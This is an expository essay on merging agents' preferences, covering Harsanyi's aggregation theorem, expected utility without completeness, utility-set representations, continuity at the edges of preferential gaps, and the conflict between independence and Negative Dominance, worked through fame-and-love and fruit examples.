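# Merging agents with incomplete preferences: Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without completeness

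## Harsanyi's theorem and the assumption of completeness

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individuals' preferences into a single group preference. Suppose that every individual in a group maximises expected utility, and that the group, treated as one decision-maker, does too. If the group also respects the unanimous preferences of its individuals, then it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used the result to defend utilitarian ethics, but the mathematics does not require the individuals to be citizens or the group to be a society. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, lists other possible applications: a family deciding for its members, the European Union deciding for its member states, a person torn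 between several moral theories, and an AI system acting for a number of people. Hänni adds that for quite a few of these it is far from obvious how, or whether, the theorem applies.

In each of these cases, several agents, the members, leave their decisions to a single agent, the merger, which has its own preference relation. The theorem assumes that the members and the merger can rank any two options they might face. Economists and philosophers have long doubted that real agents can do this, and without the assumption it is unclear what preferences a merger must have to respect its members.

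### Preferences over lotteries

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as getting outcome A for certain or tossing a coin between A and B. An agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q if it considers p at least as good as q. It strictly prefers p to q if it weakly prefers p to q but not q to p, and it is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found conditions on weak preference under which an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some number attached to outcomes. Hänni states four of them:

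- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers p to q and q to r, it weakly prefers p to r.
- Continuity: if the agent weakly prefers p to q and q to r, then it is indifferent between q and some probability mixture of p and r.
- Independence: the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when it weakly prefers a mixture of p with any third lottery r to the same mixture of q with r. What the two mixtures have in common makes no difference to how they compare.

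The number attached to each outcome is the agent's utility, and one can construct it from the agent's preferences. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with fruit. Someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, so bananas get utility 1 and coconuts 0. The utility of a strawberry is the probability s at which this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. If the person is indifferent when the gamble is a fair coin flip, strawberries get 1/2.

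The endpoints are arbitrary. A different pair of fruits would give different numbers for the same preferences. The new numbers would be the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Utility in this sense therefore has no natural zero or unit, which causes no problem while there is only one agent.

### The theorem in two forms

Two conditions can relate the merger's preferences to those of its members. Under Pareto indifference, if every member is indifferent between p and q, so is the merger. Under Pareto preference, if every member weakly prefers p to q, so does the merger. Pareto preference is the stronger condition, since applying it in both directions yields Pareto indifference.

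Suppose now that the members and the merger all satisfy the four axioms, with utility functions u₁, …, uₘ for the members and u₀ for the merger. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state Harsanyi's result in two parts. The merger satisfies Pareto indifference if and only if

u₀ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₘuₘ + c

for some weights w₁, …, wₘ and some constant c, where the weights may have either sign. It satisfies Pareto preference if and only if the same equation holds for weights none of which is negative. Harsanyi himself used the indifference condition in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point to a footnote of the same article in which he suggested adding a stronger one, under which one member's strict preference also carries over to the merger when no other member objects.

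Take two business partners and three outcomes: A suits the first partner, B suits the second, and C is a compromise.

| Outcome | Member 1 | Member 2 | Merger with weights 1 and 1 | Merger with weights −½ and −½, plus 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 9 |

Each partner prefers C, worth 6, to a coin toss between A and B, worth 5 in expectation. The merger with equal positive weights also prefers C, which it values at 12 against 10 for the coin toss. The merger in the last column violates Pareto preference, because it values the coin toss at 10 and C at 9. It still trivially satisfies Pareto indifference, because with only these three outcomes there are no two different lotteries between which both partners are indifferent. In Hänni's starker example of the same defect, a merger that maximises minus the sum of its members' utilities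 also satisfies Pareto indifference.

Pareto indifference starts to constrain the merger's utilities once there is a fourth outcome, D, worth 5 to each partner. Both partners are indifferent between D and the coin toss, so the merger must be too, which means that its utility for D must be exactly halfway between its utilities for A and B.

Hänni's proof expresses this idea geometrically. It represents a utility function over n outcomes as a vector in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate per outcome. A move from one lottery to another is also a vector, whose coordinates are the changes in probability and therefore sum to zero. The gain in expected utility from the move is the dot product of the two vectors, so an agent is indifferent to exactly those moves that are perpendicular to its utility vector.

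Suppose that u₀ is not a combination of the members' arrows and the constant arrow (1, 1, …, 1). Then u₀ has a nonzero part w at right angles to all of them. Since w is at right angles to the constant arrow, its coordinates sum to zero, so we can add a small multiple εw to the probabilities of the lottery that makes all outcomes equally likely and get another lottery. No member gains or loses from this change, but the merger gains ε times the squared length of w. This violates Pareto indifference, so u₀ must be a combination of the members' utilities and a constant.

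The stronger form allows only combinations with non-negative weights, which form a cone. If u₀ lay outside this cone, a flat boundary would separate u₀ from the cone, and there would be a move perpendicular to that boundary that every member weakly favours and the merger opposes. In the table, this is the move from the coin toss to C, where each partner gains 1 and the last merger loses 1.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the sum with less mathematics. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. Both like coconuts least, and a coconut counts as zero. In one lottery, a coin flip decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. In either lottery, each person has a fifty-fifty chance of getting the fruit they like rather than a coconut, so both are indifferent between the lotteries.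 Under the Pareto condition, the merger is indifferent too. Its value for pleasing both therefore equals the sum of its values for pleasing Ann alone and pleasing Bob alone.

Critics can also challenge the theorem over that indifference. Ann and Bob always have the same luck in the first lottery and never in the second, so anyone who values equality in itself may prefer the first. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, counts this among the principled grounds for rejecting Pareto conditions on lotteries. The objection is serious for a theory of the social good, but it has less force against a merger that exists only to serve its members. If Ann or Bob cared about equality, their own preferences would already reflect that, and they would not be indifferent between the two lotteries.

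### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that weights exist but does very little to determine them. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) discuss the difficulties in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. A stronger Pareto condition rules out negative weights, as in the example above. The weights may also not be unique. If two members have identical preferences, only the total of their weights matters, and it can be divided between them in any way. A further condition, Independent Prospects, removes this indeterminacy by requiring, for each member, some pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that member is not.

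A harder problem is that the weights have no meaning apart from the utility scales. Multiplying the second partner's utilities by ten, to 0, 100 and 60, leaves that partner's preferences unchanged. But a merger that gives both partners "equal weight" now values A at 10, B at 100 and C at 66, so it picks B instead of the compromise, C. On the original scales, the merger picks C only while neither weight is more than one and a half times the other. Beyond that, it picks the favorite of the partner with more weight.

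So the choice of weights settles whose preferences prevail, and Harsanyi's axioms provide no standard for that choice. Greaves concludes that the theorem supports at most a weighted utilitarianism, since utilities built separately from each person's own gambles have no common unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that one can always absorb the weights into the members' scales and write the result as a plain sum, but this only changes the notation and doesn't settle which weights are fair. D'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights by adding an axiom of anonymity, under which the merger is indifferent to swapping utility levels between members. Applying that axiom requires first putting the members' utilities on comparable scales.

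Amartya Sen began, and John Weymark continued, a separate and much longer dispute over whether utility of this kind measures well-being. The dispute matters if the theorem is to justify utilitarianism, but a merger needs only its members' preferences and does not need a theory of their welfare.

### Agents that cannot rank everything

Everything so far assumes completeness, which von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves treated with caution. In a passage quoted in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017), they ask the reader to accept only "for the moment" the picture of an individual whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete". Without completeness, an agent may have neither a strict preference between two options nor indifference between them, but a preferential gap, which means that it weakly prefers neither option to the other.

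A gap is easy to mistake for indifference, because in both cases the agent lacks a strict preference. Slightly improving one of the options can tell them apart, since an indifferent agent would then prefer the improved option. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz (recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*). A person can have a successful career as a clarinettist or as a lawyer, and neither seems better than the other. Suppose the law career came with a slightly higher salary. It would be better than the original law career, but it still would not seem better than the career as a clarinettist.

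The person strictly prefers the improved law career to the original. If she had been indifferent between the original and the clarinet, transitivity would require her to strictly prefer the improved law career to the clarinet. She does not, so her preferences had a gap between the original and the clarinet. Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument. R. Duncan Luce had already published a version for preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

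A person may be unable to compare two options and yet have a preference once one of them improves enough. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, describe a person who finds fame and love only roughly comparable. Leaving aside a third good in their example, she values x units of fame and y units of love at x + t·y for every t from 1/2 to 2, and she prefers one bundle to another only when it has the higher value at every such t. Suppose she can have four units of fame or four of love. The fame is worth 4, while the love is worth 2 at t = 1/2 and 8 at t = 2, so her preferences have a gap here. A fifth unit of fame does not close the gap, because 5 is still less than 8. Nine units of fame would, because four units of love are never worth more than 8.

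Not everyone accepts that examples like Raz's reveal real gaps. One career may be better without the person knowing which. Or "better than" may be vague, like "bald", so that it is indeterminate which of the usual relations holds. John Broome defends this view, and *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises the related objection that slightly improving one option cannot distinguish incomparability from such vagueness. Chang thinks the careers are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

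These disputes are mainly about value, and conclusions about value do not automatically apply to preferences. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one, so a person may still have a definite preference between them. A merger has to work from the pattern in its members' preferences. If a member has no preference between two options, and still has none after one of them is sweetened, that member violates completeness, whichever theory of value is correct.

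One source of incomplete preferences is conflict between the things an agent values. Cailloux and Destercke give a simple example of the kind of rule analysts use for decisions with several criteria. One option outranks another if it does at least as well on two criteria out of three, unless the other beats it by two points or more on some criterion. Suppose two options score (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0). The second leads on two criteria but can't outrank the first because it trails by two points on the third. The first can't outrank the second because it leads on only one criterion. The rule therefore ranks neither above the other, even though every score is known and the rule is definite.

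Another source of incomplete preferences is unsettled judgement. Cailloux and Destercke report an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which people compared a programme that would clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year with one that would clean it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them directly, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people gave the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% gave answers that implied a preference for the complete clean-up. Many such experiments have found systematic shifts, which random error does not explain.

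They are at best suggestive evidence for gaps. The beach study compared two groups, so it did not show that any one person lacked a preference, and a defender of completeness can reply that one of the two methods measures preferences badly. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer have proposed that willingness to pay a small amount to postpone a choice is a more direct sign of a gap, since someone who is merely indifferent has no reason to pay.

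Finally, the agent may be a committee. Suppose the two business partners act together only on preferences they share. Their partnership then strictly prefers C to the coin toss, but has gaps between A and B and between A and C. Danan and colleagues point out that a merger can have incomplete preferences in this way even though all its members have complete ones. They also mention a more practical reason to allow for gaps. Even if people have complete preferences, whoever aggregates those preferences may know them only in part.

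Harsanyi's theorem does not cover agents with incomplete preferences, so merging them raises three questions. Must the merged agent's preferences also be incomplete, or may it rank options that its members leave unranked? If its preferences are incomplete, what can it lose as a result when others offer it a series of trades? And if the members could bargain over the merged agent's preferences, would they agree to make them complete?

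## Expected utility without completeness

One utility function can represent a complete agent's preferences over lotteries. An agent with incomplete preferences needs a richer representation, which we have to identify before we can merge such agents. In a passage that Gorno and Rivello (2020) quote in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested that without general comparability the theory leads to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They found this more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not work it out.

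### One function that respects every preference

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) was the first systematic treatment. Robert Aumann thought that all the axioms of expected utility describe people inaccurately, but he found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He kept a single utility function but weakened the conditions on it. If the agent strictly prefers p to q, the function must give p the higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent, it must give both the same. The converses need not hold. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) calls such a function an Aumann utility.

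We can return to the person who weighs fame against love, writing (x, y) for a bundle of x units of fame and y units of love. To settle the borderline cases, we assume she weakly prefers one bundle to another exactly when x + t·y is at least as high for the first bundle as for the second at every t from 1/2 to 2. The function x + y, her valuation at t = 1, is an Aumann utility for her because a bundle worth at least as much as another at every t in this range, and more at some t, is also worth more at t = 1.

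But x + y ranks (5, 0) above (0, 4), by 5 to 4, although her preferences have a gap between those two bundles. The function x + 1.5y is also an Aumann utility for her, and it ranks (0, 4) above (5, 0), by 6 to 5. Each function describes a completion of her preferences, meaning a complete preference that keeps all of hers and fills the gaps.

An Aumann utility is still useful for making choices. An agent who picks the option with the highest expected value of x + y will never pick one when she strictly prefers another available option. But the function cannot show where the gaps in her preferences are, because someone with no gaps who values every bundle at x + y has the same Aumann utility. Evren notes that the method finds one option the agent might choose from a menu, while an economist studying indecision usually wants to know all of them.

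This modest programme depends on the exact form of the continuity axiom. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or under a stronger version of his continuity assumption.

### A set of functions

Shapley and Baucells (1998), in *Multiperson Utility*, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, replaced the single function with a set. Danan and colleagues state their result for a finite number of outcomes. Write E_p[u] for the expected value of u under lottery p. An agent's preference satisfies four axioms if and only if there is a convex set U of utility functions such that

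the agent weakly prefers p to q ⇔ E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

The axioms are reflexivity, transitivity, independence, and a form of continuity. Reflexivity, the only part of completeness that is kept, requires the agent to weakly prefer every lottery to itself. Continuity here means that if two sequences of lotteries converge, and the agent weakly prefers each lottery in the first to its counterpart in the second, then it weakly prefers the first limit to the second.

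U is the agent's utility set, and it fully determines the agent's preference. The agent is indifferent between p and q when every function in U gives them the same expected utility. It strictly prefers p when every function gives p at least as much expected utility as q and some function gives p more. There is a gap between p and q when some function gives p more and another gives q more. The preference is complete exactly when a single function can replace U, and the theorem then reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

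One can picture the set as a committee of complete agents that acts only when it is unanimous, like the two business partners. But a single person may also have a utility set because she finds several ways of weighing fame against love reasonable, even if nobody holds any of them as a settled view.

In the running example, the utility set consists of the functions x + t·y for t between 1/2 and 2. The difference in value between two bundles is linear in t, so it is enough to compare them at t = 1/2 and t = 2.

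| Bundle A | Bundle B | A's lead at t = 1/2 | A's lead at t = 2 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 2 | −4 | gap |
| (5, 0) | (0, 4) | 3 | −3 | gap |
| (8, 0) | (0, 4) | 6 | 0 | A |
| (2, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 | −6 | B |
| (5, 1) | (3, 2) | 1.5 | 0 | A |
| (2, 2) | (4, 0) | −1 | 2 | gap |

These results follow from a simple rule. If one bundle has at least as much of both goods as the other, she weakly prefers it. If switching bundles means gaining one good and losing the other, she favours the switch when the gain is at least twice the loss and opposes it when the gain is at most half the loss. When the gain is between half and twice the loss, her preferences have a gap.

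The valuation least favourable to a bundle determines how much that bundle must improve to close a gap. For (4, 0) against (0, 4), that valuation is t = 2, where the fame falls short by 4. She therefore needs four more units of fame, or two more units of love, to prefer the improved bundle. Improving (0, 4) instead takes two units of fame or four of love. With ten times as much of everything, the required improvements are ten times as large. Near the edge of a gap they are tiny. For example, a tenth of a unit of fame closes the gap between (7.9, 0) and (0, 4).

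Gaps also differ from indifference because they are not transitive. She has a gap between (4, 0) and (0, 4) and another between (0, 4) and (5, 0), but she strictly prefers (5, 0) to (4, 0).

These preferences would show up in her trading. Starting from any bundle that contains both goods, she gives up a unit of fame only for at least two units of love, and a unit of love only for at least two of fame. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler 2025) describes the general pattern, in which the set of options that an agent prefers to its current position has a kink at that position, and the agent has no single rate at which it values one good in terms of another. Gorno and Rivello give a version with a shopper who at equal prices sometimes spends everything on the first good and sometimes everything on the second. If her preferences are complete, she must be indifferent between the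 two, so when the second good becomes 50% more expensive she should buy only the first. If her preferences are incomplete, she may go on buying either.

The values in the example rise in proportion to the amounts of fame and love, but the theorem needs proportionality only in the probabilities. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) remark in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that few people's preferences satisfy independence over mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. Independence is plausible for mixtures made by chance, because the agent ends up with one thing or the other rather than a blend.

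### Why the set exists

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Each utility function defines a preference that satisfies the axioms. Reflexivity, transitivity, independence and continuity still hold when the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function gives it at least as high an expected utility, but completeness can fail.

The other half of the proof must construct the utility functions from the preference. Like Hänni's proof, it uses the difference p − q between two lotteries, which lists the change in each outcome's probability.

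The first step shows that whether the agent weakly prefers p to q depends only on the difference p − q. Suppose p − q = p′ − q′. Then p + q′ = p′ + q, so ½p + ½q′ and ½p′ + ½q are the same lottery. By independence, the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when it weakly prefers ½p + ½q′ to ½q + ½q′. Likewise, it weakly prefers p′ to q′ exactly when it weakly prefers ½p′ + ½q to ½q′ + ½q. Both comparisons are between the same two lotteries, so the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when it weakly prefers p′ to q′.

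The size of the difference p − q does not matter either. Mixing both p and q with q shows that, for any α between 0 and 1, the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when it weakly prefers αp + (1 − α)q to q. The difference in the second comparison is α(p − q), which has the same direction as p − q but is shorter.

The agent's preferences are therefore fully described by a set C of favoured directions. Stretching or shrinking a favoured direction leaves it favoured, so C is a cone. Transitivity makes C convex. From the lottery that gives every outcome the same chance, a small step in one favoured direction is a weak improvement, and a small step from there in another is too. The two steps together are then a weak improvement, so the sum of two favoured directions is also favoured. Continuity makes C closed, meaning that it includes its boundary.

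Now let U, the dual cone of C, contain every utility function u whose dot product with every direction in C is zero or more. Each function in U respects every weak preference the agent has. To show that the functions all rank p at least as high as q only when the agent does, suppose the agent does not weakly prefer p to q, so that p − q lies outside C. Since C is closed and convex, a flat boundary separates p − q from C, as in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. The direction perpendicular to that boundary is a utility function that has a non-negative dot product with everything in C and a negative one with p − q. This function therefore belongs to U and gives p less utility than q.

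In the fame and love example, C and its dual are cones in a plane, because only the expected amounts of the two goods matter to her. C runs from the direction (2, −1), two more units of fame for one fewer of love, round to (−1, 2), one fewer of fame for two more of love. Its dual runs from (1, 1/2) to (1, 2), which are the valuations at t = 1/2 and t = 2. Each edge of the dual is at right angles to an edge of C. If the range of t narrowed to 1, C would widen to a half-plane and its dual would shrink to the single direction (1, 1). In general, if an agent ranks every pair, then for every direction either it or its opposite is in C. C therefore fills at least half the space, and only one utility function, apart from changes of scale, can represent the agent's preferences.

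A preference that violates continuity shows why C must be closed. Someone who wants as much fame as possible, and cares about love only to break ties, has complete preferences that satisfy independence. The only valuations that respect all her preferences are x and its multiples. These give (0, 1) and (0, 0) the same value although she strictly prefers (0, 1), so no utility set represents her preferences.

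The proof uses independence from the first step, and some philosophers doubt that an agent with incomplete preferences should satisfy independence. The proof also assumes finitely many outcomes. Dubra and colleagues extended the theorem to outcomes that form a compact metric space, such as all amounts of money between two limits. They left open whether it holds for lotteries with finitely many possible results drawn from an arbitrary set of outcomes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, answered that it holds if the set is countable and fails otherwise, because for every uncountable set there is a preference that satisfies the axioms but has no utility set. McCarthy and colleagues found the same division for a related continuity axiom. Neither failure affects a merger choosing among finitely many outcomes.

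### How far the preference fixes the set

Like a single utility function, a utility set is not unique. Two sets represent the same preference exactly when, together with the constant functions, they generate the same closed convex cone. Multiplying each function in a set by its own positive number and adding its own constant therefore leaves the preference unchanged. So does adding averages of functions already in the set, or removing a function that the others generate.

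So the pair x + y/2 and x + 2y represents the fame-and-love preferences as well as the whole range of t does, since every valuation in between is a weighted average of these two. Adding 3x + 3y would not change the preferences, but adding x + 3y would, because she would then need twelve units of fame, not eight, before preferring them to four units of love.

Neither the number of functions in a utility set nor their spread has any meaning, so the set is not a probability distribution over tastes. For example, it makes no sense to ask how much of the fame-and-love agent is at t = 2. The arbitrary scale that complicated Harsanyi's weights also complicates merging these agents, because each function in a set now has its own scale.

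The shape of the cone determines whether finitely many utility functions are enough to represent the preference. With three outcomes, changes in probability fill a plane, where a cone has at most two edges, so finitely many functions are always enough. With four outcomes, the cone can be round, like an ice-cream cone, and no finite set is enough. Danan and colleagues use such a round utility set, with four outcomes, in a counterexample related to their aggregation theorem. They mention a finiteness axiom from Dubra and Ok that rules out such cases.

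Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, also obtains flat-sided cones, but builds them from trades among the alternatives themselves, without lotteries. If there are finitely many alternatives, the cone has finitely many edges, and linear programming can check whether every admissible utility function favours a trade. This is encouraging for computation, but it does not automatically extend to lotteries, where an agent has infinitely many comparisons to make even with four outcomes.

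### Continuity at the edge of a gap

Dropping completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms requires changing at least one other axiom. Hänni's continuity axiom requires that an agent who strictly prefers lottery A to B, and B to C, be indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C. The fame-and-love agent violates this axiom. She strictly prefers (9, 0) to (0, 4), and (0, 4) to nothing. A gamble that yields (9, 0) with probability α, and otherwise nothing, is worth 9α at every t. Four units of love are worth 4t, which varies with t, so no value of α makes her indifferent between the gamble and (0, 4).

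For an agent with a best and a worst outcome, this form of continuity would imply completeness. Every lottery would be equivalent to some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and by independence the agent ranks those gambles by the chance of the best outcome.

Weaker axioms raise a subtler version of the same problem. Two of them are standard:

- Herstein–Milnor continuity: for any lotteries p, q and r, the set of α for which the agent weakly prefers αp + (1 − α)q to r is closed. A weak preference that holds arbitrarily close to some mixture also holds at that mixture.
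- The Archimedean axiom: if the agent strictly prefers p to q, then for any r it still strictly prefers αp + (1 − α)r to q for some α strictly between 0 and 1. A strict preference survives a small enough admixture of anything else.

For complete preferences that satisfy independence, Herstein–Milnor continuity and the Archimedean axiom are equivalent. Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, studied reflexive and transitive preferences over finitely many outcomes that satisfy independence and contain at least one strict preference. He proved that if such a preference satisfies any two of Herstein–Milnor continuity, the Archimedean axiom and completeness, it also satisfies the third. An incomplete preference of this kind must therefore violate at least one of the two continuity axioms.

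Herstein–Milnor continuity and the Archimedean axiom conflict at the edge of a gap. Suppose she compares four units of love with a growing amount of fame. At seven units of fame there is a gap, and at nine she strictly prefers the fame. Eight is the limit of amounts she prefers, so continuity requires her to weakly prefer eight units of fame to the love. She does not weakly prefer the love to the fame, since at t = 1/2 the love is worth only 2, so her preference for the fame is strict. But adding any chance of getting nothing instead of the fame, however small, reopens the gap, which violates the Archimedean axiom. A complete agent avoids the conflict because it is indifferent at the point where its preference switches.

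Dubra and colleagues keep weak preference closed and accept fragile strict preferences at the boundary. Evren does the opposite, keeping strict preferences robust and giving up closed weak preference. In his theorem, the agent strictly prefers p to q exactly when every function in the set gives p a higher expected utility. There is then still a gap between eight units of fame and four of love, but the agent strictly prefers any amount of fame above eight units to four of love.

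His practical reason is that, under the closed reading, a function in the utility set may give two options the same value even though the agent strictly prefers one of them. For example, x + 2y equals 8 at both (8, 0) and (0, 4), so an agent who maximised it might pick (0, 4) although she strictly prefers (8, 0). Under Evren's conditions every function in the set is an Aumann utility, so maximising any of them never leads her to pick an option when she strictly prefers another available one. He also shows that whenever the available lotteries form a convex set, every undominated lottery maximises some function in the utility set.

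Galaabaatar and Karni take strict preference as basic and define weak preference from it. Under one natural definition, (8, 0) is at least as good as (0, 4) because every bundle strictly better than (8, 0) is also strictly better than (0, 4). But some bundles strictly better than (0, 4) are not strictly better than (8, 0). So the agent weakly prefers (8, 0) to (0, 4) and not the reverse, yet has no strict preference between them. Evren identifies this separation of strict preference from one-way weak preference as the distinctive feature of their model.

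The disagreement concerns only boundary cases, and an arbitrarily small improvement settles each of them, but it can still matter for choices near the boundary. Gorno and Rivello describe a consumer, Ann, whose utility set contains x + y and x + 2y. She has one unit of money, the first good costs 1, and the price of the second falls towards 1. As long as the second good costs more than 1, she can afford nothing that she strictly prefers to (1, 0). When its price reaches 1, she can afford (0, 1), which has the same utility as (1, 0) under x + y and twice the utility under x + 2y. Choosing (1, 0) then becomes a mistake on the closed reading but remains permissible on the open one.

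### Gaps in tastes and gaps in beliefs

So far the probabilities have been given, and the agent has hesitated because it is unsure what it wants. An agent may also hesitate because it is unsure how likely the outcomes are. Suppose someone who cares only about money compares x pounds for certain with y tickets that each pay £3 if it rains tomorrow. She regards every probability of rain from 1/6 to 2/3 as reasonable. A ticket is then worth between 50p and £2, and her preferences over pounds and tickets have the same pattern as the preferences over fame and love.

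Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call these two conditions indecisiveness in tastes and indecisiveness in beliefs. They use Francis Anscombe and Aumann's framework, in which an option assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world, such as rain or no rain, and the probabilities of the states are the agent's own. Truman Bewley's 1986 model represents indecisive beliefs with one utility function and a set of probability distributions. Ok and colleagues give axioms for representing indecisive tastes with one probability distribution and a set of utility functions.

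The two agents behave alike when they trade pounds for tickets or fame for love, but they differ in other choices. The person with unsettled beliefs can rank any two options whose results do not depend on the weather, while the person with unsettled tastes may be unable to rank some of them. A reliable forecast would also settle what the tickets are worth to the first person, but it would not help the second decide how much love is worth in fame.

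When an agent's beliefs and tastes are both unsettled, they can be hard to separate. Suppose an agent finds two views reasonable. On the first, the probability of rain is 3/4 and a unit of love is worth two of fame. On the second, the probability of rain is 1/4 and a unit of love is worth half a unit of fame. Averaging the two valuations gives rain a probability of 1/2, but makes a unit of love worth about 1.6 units of fame if it rains and about 0.9 if it does not. Tastes therefore depend on the weather in the average, though they do not in either original view. Adding the average to the agent's set of reasonable views changes none of the agent's preferences.

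Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, found that valuations of this kind are a general feature of the framework. Dropping completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms leaves a convex set of expected utilities in which tastes may depend on the state. At least one of these expected utilities must split into a probability distribution and a single utility function. Nau has to strengthen the state-independence axiom to represent the preference by such pairs alone.

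Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries with known probabilities, so only incompleteness in tastes bears on it directly. Disagreement about probabilities is a separate problem, which arises even when members have complete preferences. Danan and colleagues cite a series of results showing that when members judge probabilities for themselves, Harsanyi's kind of aggregation is impossible unless they all hold the same beliefs.

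## Does the independence axiom survive incompleteness?

Harsanyi's theorem and the utility-set theorem both assume independence. Critics have attacked that axiom since the 1950s, when Maurice Allais rejected it, and many think a reasonable person who dislikes risk may violate it. Preferential gaps are a separate reason to doubt the axiom, even for agents who are neutral about risk.

Suppose the person who weighs fame against love can choose between (4, 4) for certain and a fair coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10). At each t, the coin flip is worth 5 + 5t and the sure bundle is worth 4 + 4t, so she strictly prefers the coin flip. But she prefers neither prize to (4, 4). Ten units of fame are worth 10 at t = 2, where the sure bundle is worth 12, and ten units of love are worth 5 at t = 1/2, where the sure bundle is worth 6. She therefore prefers the coin flip even though she knows she won't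 prefer the prize she gets to the bundle she turned down.

### Negative Dominance

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proposes an axiom that rules this pattern out. Under Negative Dominance, an agent strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q only if it strictly prefers some possible outcome of p to some possible outcome of q.

The axiom is hard to deny for complete preferences. If the agent prefers no outcome of p to any outcome of q, then it finds every outcome of q at least as good as every outcome of p, and it has no reason to prefer p. This inference fails when preferences are incomplete, but the axiom keeps much of its appeal. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines offering someone all three options at once, here (4, 4), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and finding that she has no preference between any two. We then offer her instead a choice between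 (4, 4) and a coin flip over the other two. If she does not care about gambling as such, it would be odd for this choice to be easy.

Lederman's theorem derives the conflict between independence and Negative Dominance from much less than a utility set. An agent with a utility set values a lottery only by the expected amounts of each good. These are the same for the coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) as for one between (10, 10) and nothing, although only the first always gives her one good at the expense of the other. The theorem replaces the utility set with Unidimensional Expectations: if only one good varies between a lottery's outcomes, the agent is indifferent between the lottery and the expected amount of that good. This is little more than a definition of valuing each good linearly and being risk-neutral. Lederman proves that an agent who satisfies it, wants more of both goods and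 has gaps over suitable trades between them must violate either independence or Negative Dominance.

Lederman's construction requires an agent's highest and lowest exchange rates to differ by a factor of more than four. This agent's differ by a factor of exactly four, but a slightly different argument from the same principles gives the result.

1. She is indifferent between (4, 4) and a lottery with a 40% chance of (10, 4) and a 60% chance of (0, 4), because only fame varies. Splitting the love in the same way gives a 16% chance of (10, 10), 24% of (10, 0), 24% of (0, 10) and 36% of nothing.
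2. She weakly prefers (30, 0) to (10, 10), since it has 20 more units of fame for 10 fewer of love. She weakly prefers (0, 30) to (10, 10) for the corresponding reason. Replacing the 16% chance of (10, 10) with an 8% chance of each therefore makes the lottery at least as good.
3. Combine the 8% chance of (30, 0) with half of the chance of nothing, which is 18%. This amounts to a 26% chance of playing a gamble over fame alone, with an expected prize of about 9.2 units. She is indifferent between that gamble and 9.2 units of fame for certain. The same holds for love.
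4. The lottery now gives a 24% chance of (10, 0), 26% of (9.2, 0), 24% of (0, 10) and 26% of (0, 9.2). The original coin flip is the same lottery with each 9.2 raised to 10, so she strictly prefers the coin flip to it, and hence to (4, 4).

Independence justifies every replacement of one part of a lottery with another. Lederman also proves a version with weaker assumptions, so the conflict remains even if the agent cares less about each further unit of a good or dislikes risk.

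### Which axiom to reject

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject Negative Dominance. In their example, a job offer comes with a choice between a fixed package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation and a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin flip averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and vacation linearly would presumably choose the fixed package, even if she prefers it to neither of the packages the flip could give her. Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance gives too much importance to overall rankings. She cares about money and vacation, and the fixed package offers more of both in expectation.

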